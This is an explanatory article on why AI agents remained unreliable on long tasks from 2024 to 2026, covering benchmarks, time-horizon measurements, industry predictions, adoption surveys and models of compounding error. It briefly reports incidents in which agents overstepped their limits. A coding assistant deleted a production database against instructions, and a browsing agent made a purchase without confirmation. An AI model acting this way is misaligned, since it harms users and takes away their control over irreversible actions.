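# Why AI agents remained unreliable on long tasks despite the 2024–2026 push to build them

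## Agents, long tasks and reliability

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text) that works towards a goal in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search or a code editor, reads the result and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one message and waits for the next, an agent may take hundreds of actions before a person looks at the work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of agent use by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found no agreed definition of an agent and defined one as any AI system with tools that let it act. As The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* explains, an agent works out a sequence of steps and then carries it out, whereas ordinary automation executes a fixed sequence.

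From 2024 on, AI companies invested heavily in agents and presented them as able to do long, multi-step work on their own. Test scores rose fast, but reliability did not keep pace. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of releases. It also lists incidents from actual use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against its instructions, and Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

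### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip from New York to Chicago, leaving Tuesday and returning Thursday, with a hotel, for under 700 dollars in total. The agent consists of a model and a harness. The model only reads and writes text. The harness, a conventional program around the model, does everything else. It runs the tools, keeps the record and enforces limits on what the agent may do. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle between model and harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a booking agent would work the same way.

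The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will read, from standing rules, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model replies with a short plan (flight first, then a hotel with whatever money remains) and a tool call, a piece of text that requests a flight search for those cities and dates. The harness runs the search, adds the list of flights to the prompt and sends the whole record back to the model. The cheapest flight costs 310 dollars, so the next tool call requests hotels at 390 or less for the two nights. The search finds one at 360, which would bring the total to 670, and the model requests that room. The hotel's system then returns a price of 410 with taxes, which raises the total to 720 dollars.

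A good agent takes the new figure into account, searches again, finds a room for 300 and books the trip for 610. A worse one overlooks that number in a long record and pays anyway. If the agent had already bought a non-refundable flight, it would have fewer options left even if it read the hotel price correctly. A cautious harness can hold each payment until the user approves it, but this takes up the user's attention.

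The loop stops when the model writes a message that contains no tool call, such as "Your trip is booked". In Bolin's account, this message returns control to the user. The stopping rule doesn't check whether the trip was actually booked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome. In its flight-booking example, the transcript may end with a confirmation, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

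Testers can check an agent's work by inspecting the database instead of relying on the agent's closing message. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) did this for simulated customer service at a shop and an airline. A second language model played the customer, and a program compared the final database with the one correct end state. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass this check while skipping a confirmation that the company's policy requires. Anthropic describes the opposite error on a successor to the test, where Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight booking because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model, so the same model can do better or worse in a different harness.

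### Four measures of length

The simplest way to measure a task's length is to count its steps, where a step is one action by the agent together with the result it reads back. The Chicago trip takes about six steps.

The amount of text the model processes grows faster than the number of steps, because the harness sends the growing record to the model again at every step. Engineers count this text in tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the model reads 95,000 tokens over ten steps and 5.45 million over a hundred, about 57 times as many. Bolin confirms that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, though reusing earlier computation can bring the growth in computation needed to run the model back to roughly linear. A model can also take only a limited amount of text into account at once,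 called its context window, and hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the record with a shorter version and continues.

Headlines about AI agents focus on how long they can run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* reports that the model stayed focused for more than 30 hours on complex tasks. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, relays the company's claim that the model built an entire application in a run of that length. Runs in everyday use are much shorter. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median time between a user's message and the agent's stop was about 45 seconds. Even the 99.9th percentile only grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a more capable model may finish the same job sooner.

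The remaining measure is the time a skilled human would need for the same task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses it to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that the time horizon measures difficulty and does not directly measure how long an agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

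An agent that runs for 30 hours has not necessarily done 30 hours of human work. For example, an agent looking for a fault in a program whose test suite takes 20 minutes might change a line, run the tests, and fail 60 times. It would spend 20 hours waiting for the tests, and perhaps another 10 rereading files and undoing its own changes. A programmer who knew where to look might have fixed the fault in two hours. One commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, bluntly said that anyone can get a model to work "continuously" for 30 hours by slowing it down.

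According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on a single assignment for more than 24 hours, but gave no details of the work. METR estimated that the same model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. The two numbers are compatible because the first is how long the model ran and the second is how long a person would need for the task. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a later run of about 25 hours that used 13 million tokens and produced some 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. Those figures don't show how long a competent team would have needed.

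The error can also go the other way. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had Claude Opus 4.7 rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines without access to the original code. Claude took 14 hours. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks, which at 40 hours a week is 6 to 49 times as long. The wide range shows how imprecise estimates of human time can be when nobody has timed a person doing the task.

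The length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it would take a person, also depends on who picks the tasks and who helps. In METR's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. Anthropic (2026) estimated the same 50% point from records of actual use. It was about 3.5 hours when businesses and developers used the model through their own software, and about 19 hours in the Claude.ai chat application. Claude.ai users could break a job into pieces and correct the model along the way, and they tended to bring jobs they expected to work. The 19-hour figure is therefore better evidence about a person and a model working together than about an agent working alone. Both of Anthropic's estimates also rely on Claude's own ratings of whether the tasks succeeded.

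A long-horizon task requires many steps that depend on one another, as when each repair to a complex system exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. Volume alone does not make a task long. On METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

### Capability and reliability

An agent that books a trip to Chicago correctly once may fail at the same booking next week, because a model's output varies from run to run. The agent is capable of the task if it can ever do it, but it is reliable only if it does it every time.

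Two measures keep these apart. Pass@k, which comes from research on code generation, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. If a single run at some task succeeds with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ,

and the score on a whole test is the average over its tasks. Nobody knows *p* in practice. Testers run each task *n* times and take, for pass^k, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure.

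An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds) of 99.999999% and a pass^8 (the chance that all eight succeed) of 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10% averages 90% on both measures. As Rabanser and colleagues stress, average accuracy does not distinguish between these two agents, though they are very different to a user. The first has a 10% chance of failing on any task, so the user has to check every result. With the second, the user can learn within a few weeks which tasks not to give it, and the rest need little checking.

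An agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and some tasks are neither certain successes nor certain failures. In 2024 GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks in τ-bench on a single run. Its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. That figure would have been 2% if every task had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if each task were a certain success or a certain failure. METR found a similar mixture for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

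Claims that an agent "always" succeeds at a task need some care. METR's current procedure runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. An agent can therefore succeed in every one of a handful of runs and still fail often enough that a business would notice within a week.

The right measure depends on whether there is a way to tell good results from bad ones. A programmer with a thorough test suite can have an agent write eight versions and keep one that passes, so pass@8 is the relevant figure. Eight attempts at booking the Chicago trip would produce eight sets of tickets. Customer service, payments and most work with outside parties have the same problem, so every run has to be right.

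### Three standards for a lag

Whether agents have lagged depends on what they are compared with. Companies' announcements are the obvious standard, but they are usable only when they name a task and a date. The industry promoted 2025 as the year of AI agents. The Decoder recalls that by December, commentators were calling the agentic revolution a failure because people were still just chatting with models. The Decoder disagreed, because ordinary models had by then learned to plan, search and run code within a single answer. Both sides had a case, since "year of agents" does not specify how much work an agent will finish unsupervised.

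METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown by a factor of 2.4 in the nine months after the paper, but METR (2026) estimated that it grew by a factor of about six. Agents were therefore improving faster than the earlier trend, at least on the self-contained, mostly software tasks that METR uses.

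The third standard is the reliability users need before they stop supervising, and it is much harder to meet. METR notes that some tasks, where errors are serious and hard to detect, are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users. They still supervise the agent, but they save effort by watching and stepping in instead of approving actions in advance. Longer time horizons may not reduce that effort in proportion because, according to METR, an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

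## What companies announced and what arrived

Several of the best-known predictions about agents date from January 2025. In the most quoted, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change the output of companies. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that ChatGPT would begin to do things in the real world, such as filling in online forms and booking restaurants. *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* (RealClearBooks, 2025), which carries the opening of a New Yorker article by the computer scientist Cal Newport, quotes Weil's later promise that OpenAI would do this, "no question".

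Marc Benioff, who runs the business-software company Salesforce, was also in Davos. He called agents "digital labor" and said that today's chief executives were probably the last to manage only humans, according to Axios' *Salesforce chief predicts today's CEOs will be the last with all-human workforces* (2025). The American Bazaar reports that he also claimed Salesforce was on track for one billion deployed agents by the end of the year.

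City AM's *2025 was set to be the year of AI agents* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that 2025 would be the year AI "can do what a PhD student is able to do". In Davos, he described a "virtual collaborator" for the office. He expected it that year but, as The Decoder noted, was careful not to promise it.

None of these men said what would count as success. The table proposes a test for each prediction.

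| Prediction for 2025 | What would have fulfilled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | Companies produce measurably more because agents do part of the work unsupervised | Partly, in software |
| Weil: ChatGPT fills in forms and books restaurants | Ordinary users hand over such errands and rarely have to check or redo them | A product arrived, but it could get stuck on a simple form |
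| Amodei: AI does what a PhD student can do | An agent takes a research question to a result that examiners would accept | Beginning, by Amodei's own account in 2026 |
| Amodei: a "virtual collaborator" | An agent codes, tests, writes documents and messages colleagues, and reports back only now and then | Mostly the coding part |
| Benioff: one billion agents | A count of agents in use, with a definition of "agent" | Unclear: 18,000 sales deals by December |

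Altman's sentence is almost impossible to falsify if read literally. He wrote "may" and "the first", so one useful agent in one company would satisfy the first half. Only the second half, about output, is worth testing.

The press soon dropped the hedges. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?*, which dates Altman's post to 6 January, opened with the news that agents "will" join the workforce. City AM reported that 99% of 1,000 developers in an IBM survey were developing agents. But in *AI agents in 2025*, Belcic and Stryker wrote that the 99% were "exploring or developing" them, and IBM's Maryam Ashoori said that most products on the market only added rudimentary planning and tool use to a language model. Part of the disappointment at the end of 2025 was therefore about a firmer promise than Altman had made, although Weil's "no question" was unhedged.

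Weil's examples are also the best test, because anyone can see whether a form is complete. In 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which operates websites for the user. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes the agent spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. One run can't establish a failure rate, and Newport chose this one to illustrate an argument, but drop-down menus are a very common part of online forms. Operator made the opposite error when it completed a purchase without the user's confirmation.

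Amodei's comparison is harder to judge because PhD students both pass difficult exams and spend years on an unanswered question, abandoning approaches that fail and eventually defending a result. A model could match the first long before the second. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with models "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and going further in code. "Beginning to" is a weaker claim than the one for 2025, and he added that the frontier was uneven.

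Amodei's prediction of a virtual collaborator was more detailed. He said it would write code, test it, deploy it to a test system, talk to coworkers, and write design documents and emails. Claude Code does the coding tasks on that list. The collaborator was also supposed to work on its own and check in "every once in a while". Claude Code's median stretch of work was 45 seconds, so it checked in very often, though some stretches were short only because the user had asked for something small.

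Amodei also forecast, at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, that AI would soon write 90% of code. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, though a company that builds coding agents is the most likely to reach that figure. Fortune (2026) judges that Amodei has been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive but less accurate about their effects. In his January 2026 essay, he predicted that AI would be as capable as all humans within two years but would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because the technology would take time to spread.

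Benioff's remark about the last all-human workforces had no deadline, so the end of 2025 could not refute it. Nor could it refute his figure of three to twelve trillion dollars for digital labour or the figure in Salesforce's *The Key to Tapping a $6T Digital Labor Opportunity* (2025), which are guesses at the size of a market. The figure of a billion agents did have a deadline. *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* (Kell, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Salesforce had closed 18,000 deals for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. A billion agents would come to about 56,000 per deal, which seems implausible unless Salesforce counts as an "agent" something that does much less than a worker.

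### Agents in service

Salesforce tried Agentforce on its own customers first. Benioff said the company's help site received some 32,000 enquiries a week, of which about 10,000 used to go to a human. According to the 311 Institute, he said that number fell to 5,000 after Agentforce went live, and that the agents handled 83% successfully. City AM reports that Salesforce cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because, Benioff said, it needed fewer people.

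These are large changes, and a company would be unlikely to cut 4,000 support jobs if the agents did nothing. But the figures come from the seller, and it is not clear what "successfully" means. It may mean only that the enquiry never reached a human. If 5,000 of 32,000 enquiries reach a human, 84% do not, which is very close to Benioff's 83%. Such a count may not distinguish a customer who gives up from one whose problem is solved. An independent test would have to check whether individual customers got what they came for.

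Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's Agentforce, told Kell that at first customers asked questions the agent couldn't answer and some replies took too long. Salesforce then made it faster, and by December 2025 the agent had taken part in more than two million interactions.

Other companies had also reported results by then. Capital One, the American bank, offers car dealers an agent called Chat Concierge, which answers buyers' questions and schedules test drives. The bank says the agent is 55% more successful at turning enquiries into buyers. PepsiCo uses agents to test software. They sped up the checks and found gaps its staff would have missed. The property company JLL had 34 agents in discovery and development, including one that adjusts a building's temperature after a tenant complains.

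A mistake in any of these jobs does little harm. If Chat Concierge books a test drive for the wrong hour, the dealer can call the customer and reschedule. Capital One chose the task partly because Prem Natarajan, its head of enterprise AI, wanted to start "at the low end of the risk spectrum". A bank can't judge from good results on this task whether it could let an agent approve car loans.

### Money, adoption and returns

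Companies put money into agents well before they had evidence of returns. Salesforce and Oracle spent billions, according to the Cyprus Mail (2025). City AM cites a survey of 300 executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 88% planned to raise their AI spending in the next year because of agents. Buyers as a whole were more cautious. The research firm Gartner polled 3,412 webinar attendees in January 2025. According to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner* (2025), 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% said it had invested conservatively, 8% said it had not invested, and 31% were waiting or unsure. People who sign up for a webinar on such a subject are probably keener than average.

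The best recent figures on adoption come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey based on a survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. The respondents came from 97 countries, and McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Among organisations with more than a billion dollars in annual revenue, 40% were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at about 22%.

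Agents had spread to more large companies, but their use within most of them remained limited. A multinational counts as scaling agents even if it uses them only on its IT helpdesk, and the shares for individual functions are much smaller. In 2026, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. In the previous year's survey, according to City AM, the share was no more than 10% in any single function.

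Surveys that ask about actual operation tend to find less adoption. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte found in 2025 that 30% of organisations were exploring agents and 11% had them in production, as Kell reports. In 2026 the research firm Forrester found that three quarters of business leaders said they were adopting agents, but only a small minority used anything beyond "agentish" chatbots in their operations. ITPro's *'Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it'* reports both Forrester's findings and a study by the software company Dynatrace in which about half of organisations were stuck at the pilot stage.

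The results of such surveys depend on what respondents call an agent. McKinsey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, but it can't check what each respondent has installed. Many vendors have relabelled chatbots and older automation as agents. Gartner calls this "agent washing" and estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of companies that claim to sell agents actually do. The relabelling probably inflates adoption figures, and perhaps also complaints about agents, since some disappointed buyers were using chatbots or older automation.

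Reports of profit gains from AI have grown less than adoption. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents said that AI had added to their organisation's EBIT (profit before interest and tax), about the same share as in 2025. The question covers AI of every kind, including chatbots and forecasting software, although people commonly cite the figure as a verdict on agents. It is also a yes-or-no question, so a company whose profits rose by 0.1% because of a chatbot in 2025 and by 3% because of agents in 2026 would answer yes both times.

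In the same survey, the share of respondents who met a stricter test, attributing at least 5% of EBIT to AI and calling its effect significant, was also unchanged, at about 6%. If agents had begun to transform many large companies by the middle of 2026, that share should have grown.

Individual workers are far more positive, with 80% of respondents saying AI had improved their own productivity. Both answers can be true, because an analyst who finishes a report an hour early may use the hour to improve it or may go home, and neither shows up in the company's accounts. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise* shows a similar gap among 3,500 senior leaders: 81% said AI had sped up decisions and their execution, but only 25% were deeply transforming the business.

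In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only about half that share reported that it had. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the next year rose to 39%.

Gartner (2025) made the best-known pessimistic forecast in June 2025, predicting that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. That date has not yet come, so the figure can't be cited as a failure rate. Even at the end of 2027, the forecast will be hard to check without a list of the projects that existed in 2025. The accompanying webinar poll measured investment and can't be used to estimate how many projects will end. A cancellation may also reveal little about the technology, since a company might drop its home-made agent for a cheaper one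 on the market and be satisfied with it.

In August 2025, Gartner also forecast that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. This doesn't contradict its other forecast, because vendors can add agents to software faster than customers find a use for them.

### Software as the partial exception

Software engineers took up agents sooner than most other workers, and there is more evidence that their output changed. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation was scaling coding agents, as did 31% of those at larger companies. 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. That comes close to Altman's description of agents that "materially change the output of companies", since these firms are making software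 they would otherwise have bought. The survey doesn't show how well this software works or who will maintain it in the long run.

Two studies of developers measured output more directly. A study of 802 developers by He and co-authors found 2.09 times the pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that someone has to review and accept, so the count goes up before anyone knows whether the change was worth making. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%.

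Some of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose a release takes a team 100 hours, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. With a 180% increase, the team codes 2.8 times as fast, so the 36 hours shrink to 13. The release now takes 77 hours, and the team can put out 30% more releases in the same time. On these invented numbers, releases would rise by only 30% even if the agents were as productive as the activity figure implies. But the gap would look the same if much of the new code were padding or repairs to the agents' own mistakes, and counts of activity and releases can't separate these explanations.

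In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that success also depended on how well users understood the problem, not on whether they had trained as programmers. People with moderate knowledge of a field did almost as well as experts. An accountant who knows how a tax calculation should come out can use the agent to build it and will notice when the total is wrong. Anthropic sells the tool, so it has an interest in the results, but this finding is unfavorable to the idea of an agent that works alone.

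Newport complained that nothing like Claude Code appeared for other kinds of work. A commenter on his post suggested that the reason might be commercial as well as technical. The commenter argued that a coding agent promises savings to the executives who decide what to buy, while an agent that orders plane tickets mostly benefits consumers. The commenter also thought coding was the easier problem because it has more structure.

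### Two verdicts on 2025

Newport concluded that agents had fallen short of their hype and that nobody yet knew how to build the promised digital employees. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told him that the technology behind agents would never deliver them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of a "Decade of the Agent" rather than a year. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also said that agents had come more slowly than expected.

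The Decoder, which took the opposite view, gives the example of OpenAI's o3 model analysing an image. The model searched the web for context, wrote a program to zoom in, searched again and then answered, though no human had laid out those steps. A chatbot from two years earlier would only have described the picture. People who used such models in 2025 were using agents, usually without noticing.

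The Decoder and Newport both cite accurate facts, but they judge agents by different tests. The Decoder's test is whether models can choose their own steps, which they can, while Newport's is whether a manager can assign an agent a project as she would assign it to an employee. Newport's test is fairer because Altman's prediction was about the workforce and the output of companies, and outside software the evidence from 2025 supports Newport. The Decoder concedes much of this. It recommends surrounding agents with conventional automation, mainly because they are often too unpredictable.

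Newport wrote in early 2026, and his judgement may become outdated. The rise from 27% to 40% among large companies came in the months around his article, and it is too large to be explained only by the word "agent" becoming fashionable.

### The agent or the company

An agent project can disappoint a company for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose four manufacturers each want an agent to pay their suppliers' invoices. At the first, the agent misreads 1,450 dollars as 14,500, which is its own failure. At the second, it reads the invoice correctly but sends the money to a closed bank account because nobody updated the supplier's record. At the third, it has no permission to open the payment system. At the fourth, everything works, but the finance director still signs every payment by hand, so the company saves no time. In a survey, all four companies might answer that their agent project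 had not paid off.

Gartner (2025) surveyed marketing-technology leaders in October of that year. Of those with agents in pilots or in use, 45% said that vendors' agents did not deliver the promised business performance. Half of the leaders surveyed said that their own organisation lacked the technical and data foundations to deploy agents. Many could have given both answers, so the figures don't show how much of the problem lay with vendors and how much with their customers.

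Most consultants and vendors blame customers for the gap between what was announced and what arrived. Brian Hopkins of Forrester told ITPro's readers that the gap "isn't about models or ambition" and named orchestration, control and trust instead. IBM's Chris Hay said in early 2025 that most organisations weren't "agent-ready" because they had not yet given software access to their internal systems. City AM cites Deloitte's finding that many organisations lack the data hygiene and governance that agents need. Lari Hämäläinen of McKinsey told Kell that companies also have to decide who will oversee the agents. They may all be right, but their firms all sell help with these problems.

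Anushree Verma, an analyst at Gartner, which also sells advice, blamed the models in June 2025. In The Nation Thailand's *Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled*, she said they lacked the maturity to achieve complex business goals autonomously or follow nuanced instructions over time. Several generations of models have been released since then.

McKinsey's figures offer some evidence that adoption depends on the company as well as the model. Adoption grew by half among large organisations and hardly at all among small ones, though both can buy the same models, so better models alone can't explain the difference. Large companies have more staff to connect systems, clean up records and write rules for agents, and they can spread the cost over more work. About one respondent in five said that the running costs of AI limited its use, and small companies may reach that limit sooner.

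There is equally good evidence that agents fail even when they are fully integrated with the systems they use. The simulated shop in τ-bench had accurate records, working tools and a written policy, and the agent had all the permissions it needed. GPT-4o still failed about four in ten of its tasks. Newer models do better, but their reliability has risen slowly. The fourteen minutes at the drop-down menu also look like this kind of failure, since the agent was using a website built for the general public.

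Each cause makes the other worse. Forrester describes a "trust tax", the cost of logging every action an agent takes so that the company can defend it to an auditor. Much of this organisational expense exists because agents make mistakes, though regulated companies would have to pay some of it for human staff as well. If the invoice agent misreads one amount in fifty, the finance director has to check nearly all of them, instead of the small monthly sample that would be enough if it misread one in a million. The company then has good reason to be slow to integrate the agent.

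## How small errors compound over many steps

An agent that reads each invoice with 98% accuracy has only a 36% chance of getting through a batch of fifty without a mistake. The simplest explanation of why agents do worse on long tasks is that the chance of a mistake grows in the same way with each step of a single task.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* if the earlier ones were right, and one wrong step spoils the result. The agent then completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it would complete all six steps of the Chicago trip 74% of the time, and it would complete longer tasks much less often.

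| Chance of getting a step right | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column comes from setting *p*ⁿ equal to one half and taking logarithms, which gives *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). When the error rate 1 − *p* is small, ln(*p*) is almost exactly −(1 − *p*), so *n* is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore allows about ten times as many steps before the chance of success falls to one half.

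Compounding can also work in the agents' favour. Suppose a new model errs on one step in 1,000 where the old one erred on one in 100. Its score on a ten-step test rises only modestly, from 90% to 99%, but the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Users who need better than even odds can rely on it only for much shorter tasks. To finish a hundred steps 99% of the time, an agent has to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

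### A half-life for agents

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, and two testers might count the steps of the same task differently. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided the problem by replacing steps with minutes of human working time. In his model an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute, if it hasn't failed yet, is the same at every point in the task. Its chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person time *t* is then

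S(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) = 2^(−*t*/T₅₀),

where λ is the hazard rate and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, and T₅₀ is the agent's half-life.

Ord used the model to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by simply carrying on. Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

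The model also fixes the ratio between time horizons at different success rates. The horizon at success rate *q* is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. The 69 matches the table because an agent that gets each block of work right 99% of the time can complete 69 blocks in a row before its chance of getting them all right falls to one half. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

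In METR's first data, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. His curve has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and it seemed to fit about as well. He judged this by drawing the curves over METR's chart, and he recommended a formal test.

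### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Later models departed further from the ratio predicted by a constant hazard rate. On METR's original task suite, which it used for models up to November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes, a ratio of 0.32.

A suite of tasks can produce such a ratio even if the hazard rate within every task is constant. Suppose 60% of the tasks are easy for the agent, which has a half-life of 18 hours on them, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Overall, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person 28 minutes and 50% of tasks that take 4 hours 46 minutes, nearly the same as Opus 4.5. Its success rate falls by 32 points between the very shortest tasks and one-hour tasks, mostly because it starts to fail the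 hard ones. It falls by only 7 or 8 points between four-hour and eight-hour tasks, because the agent was already failing almost all the hard ones and its success rate on the easy ones declines slowly.

These numbers are invented, but METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real tasks vary in this way. Among tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Ord himself raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, noting that an average over tasks with different constant hazard rates would look like a hazard rate that falls as tasks get longer.

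The mixture also makes an 80% horizon ambiguous. In the example, it is 28 minutes for a task drawn at random but 5 hours 48 minutes for an easy one. Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted a model to METR's data in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. According to a later paper by Ruiqi Zhao, Moss found that the 80% horizon differed by about a factor of ten depending on whether it was calculated for a typical task or for all tasks of that length. A statistician who works with METR agreed in the comments that the average over all tasks was the right one to use. But a user who can recognise the easy tasks in advance can safely hand over much longer ones than that average suggests.

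Some of the gap comes from the way METR fits its curve. The curve has to approach a 100% success rate on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that these failures flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. As an experiment, METR's analyst changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's record. The 80% horizon went from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth.

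### Does the risk fall during a task?

The low ratio could also mean that an agent really does become less likely to fail the further it gets. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of how long machines and patients survive:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ).

Here *s* sets the overall length of task the agent can manage, and *k* sets how the hazard rate changes as the task goes on. The rate is constant when *k* = 1, as in Ord's model. It rises when *k* is above 1, as for a car part that wears out, and falls when *k* is below 1, as for infants who survive their first months. In METR's data, *k* was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people attempting the same tasks. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and its *k*.

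In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. Its unusually low ratio had led him to expect a *k* close to the human value, but its *k* was similar to that of other models.

The difference matters most to users who need high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Researchers can't tell from the data which curve is right at such high success rates. Hamilton compared the fits for 14 language models and found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven and METR's for the other seven. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and he calls the true figure "deeply uncertain".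 Hamilton estimates that detecting the difference from failures on easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 such tasks.

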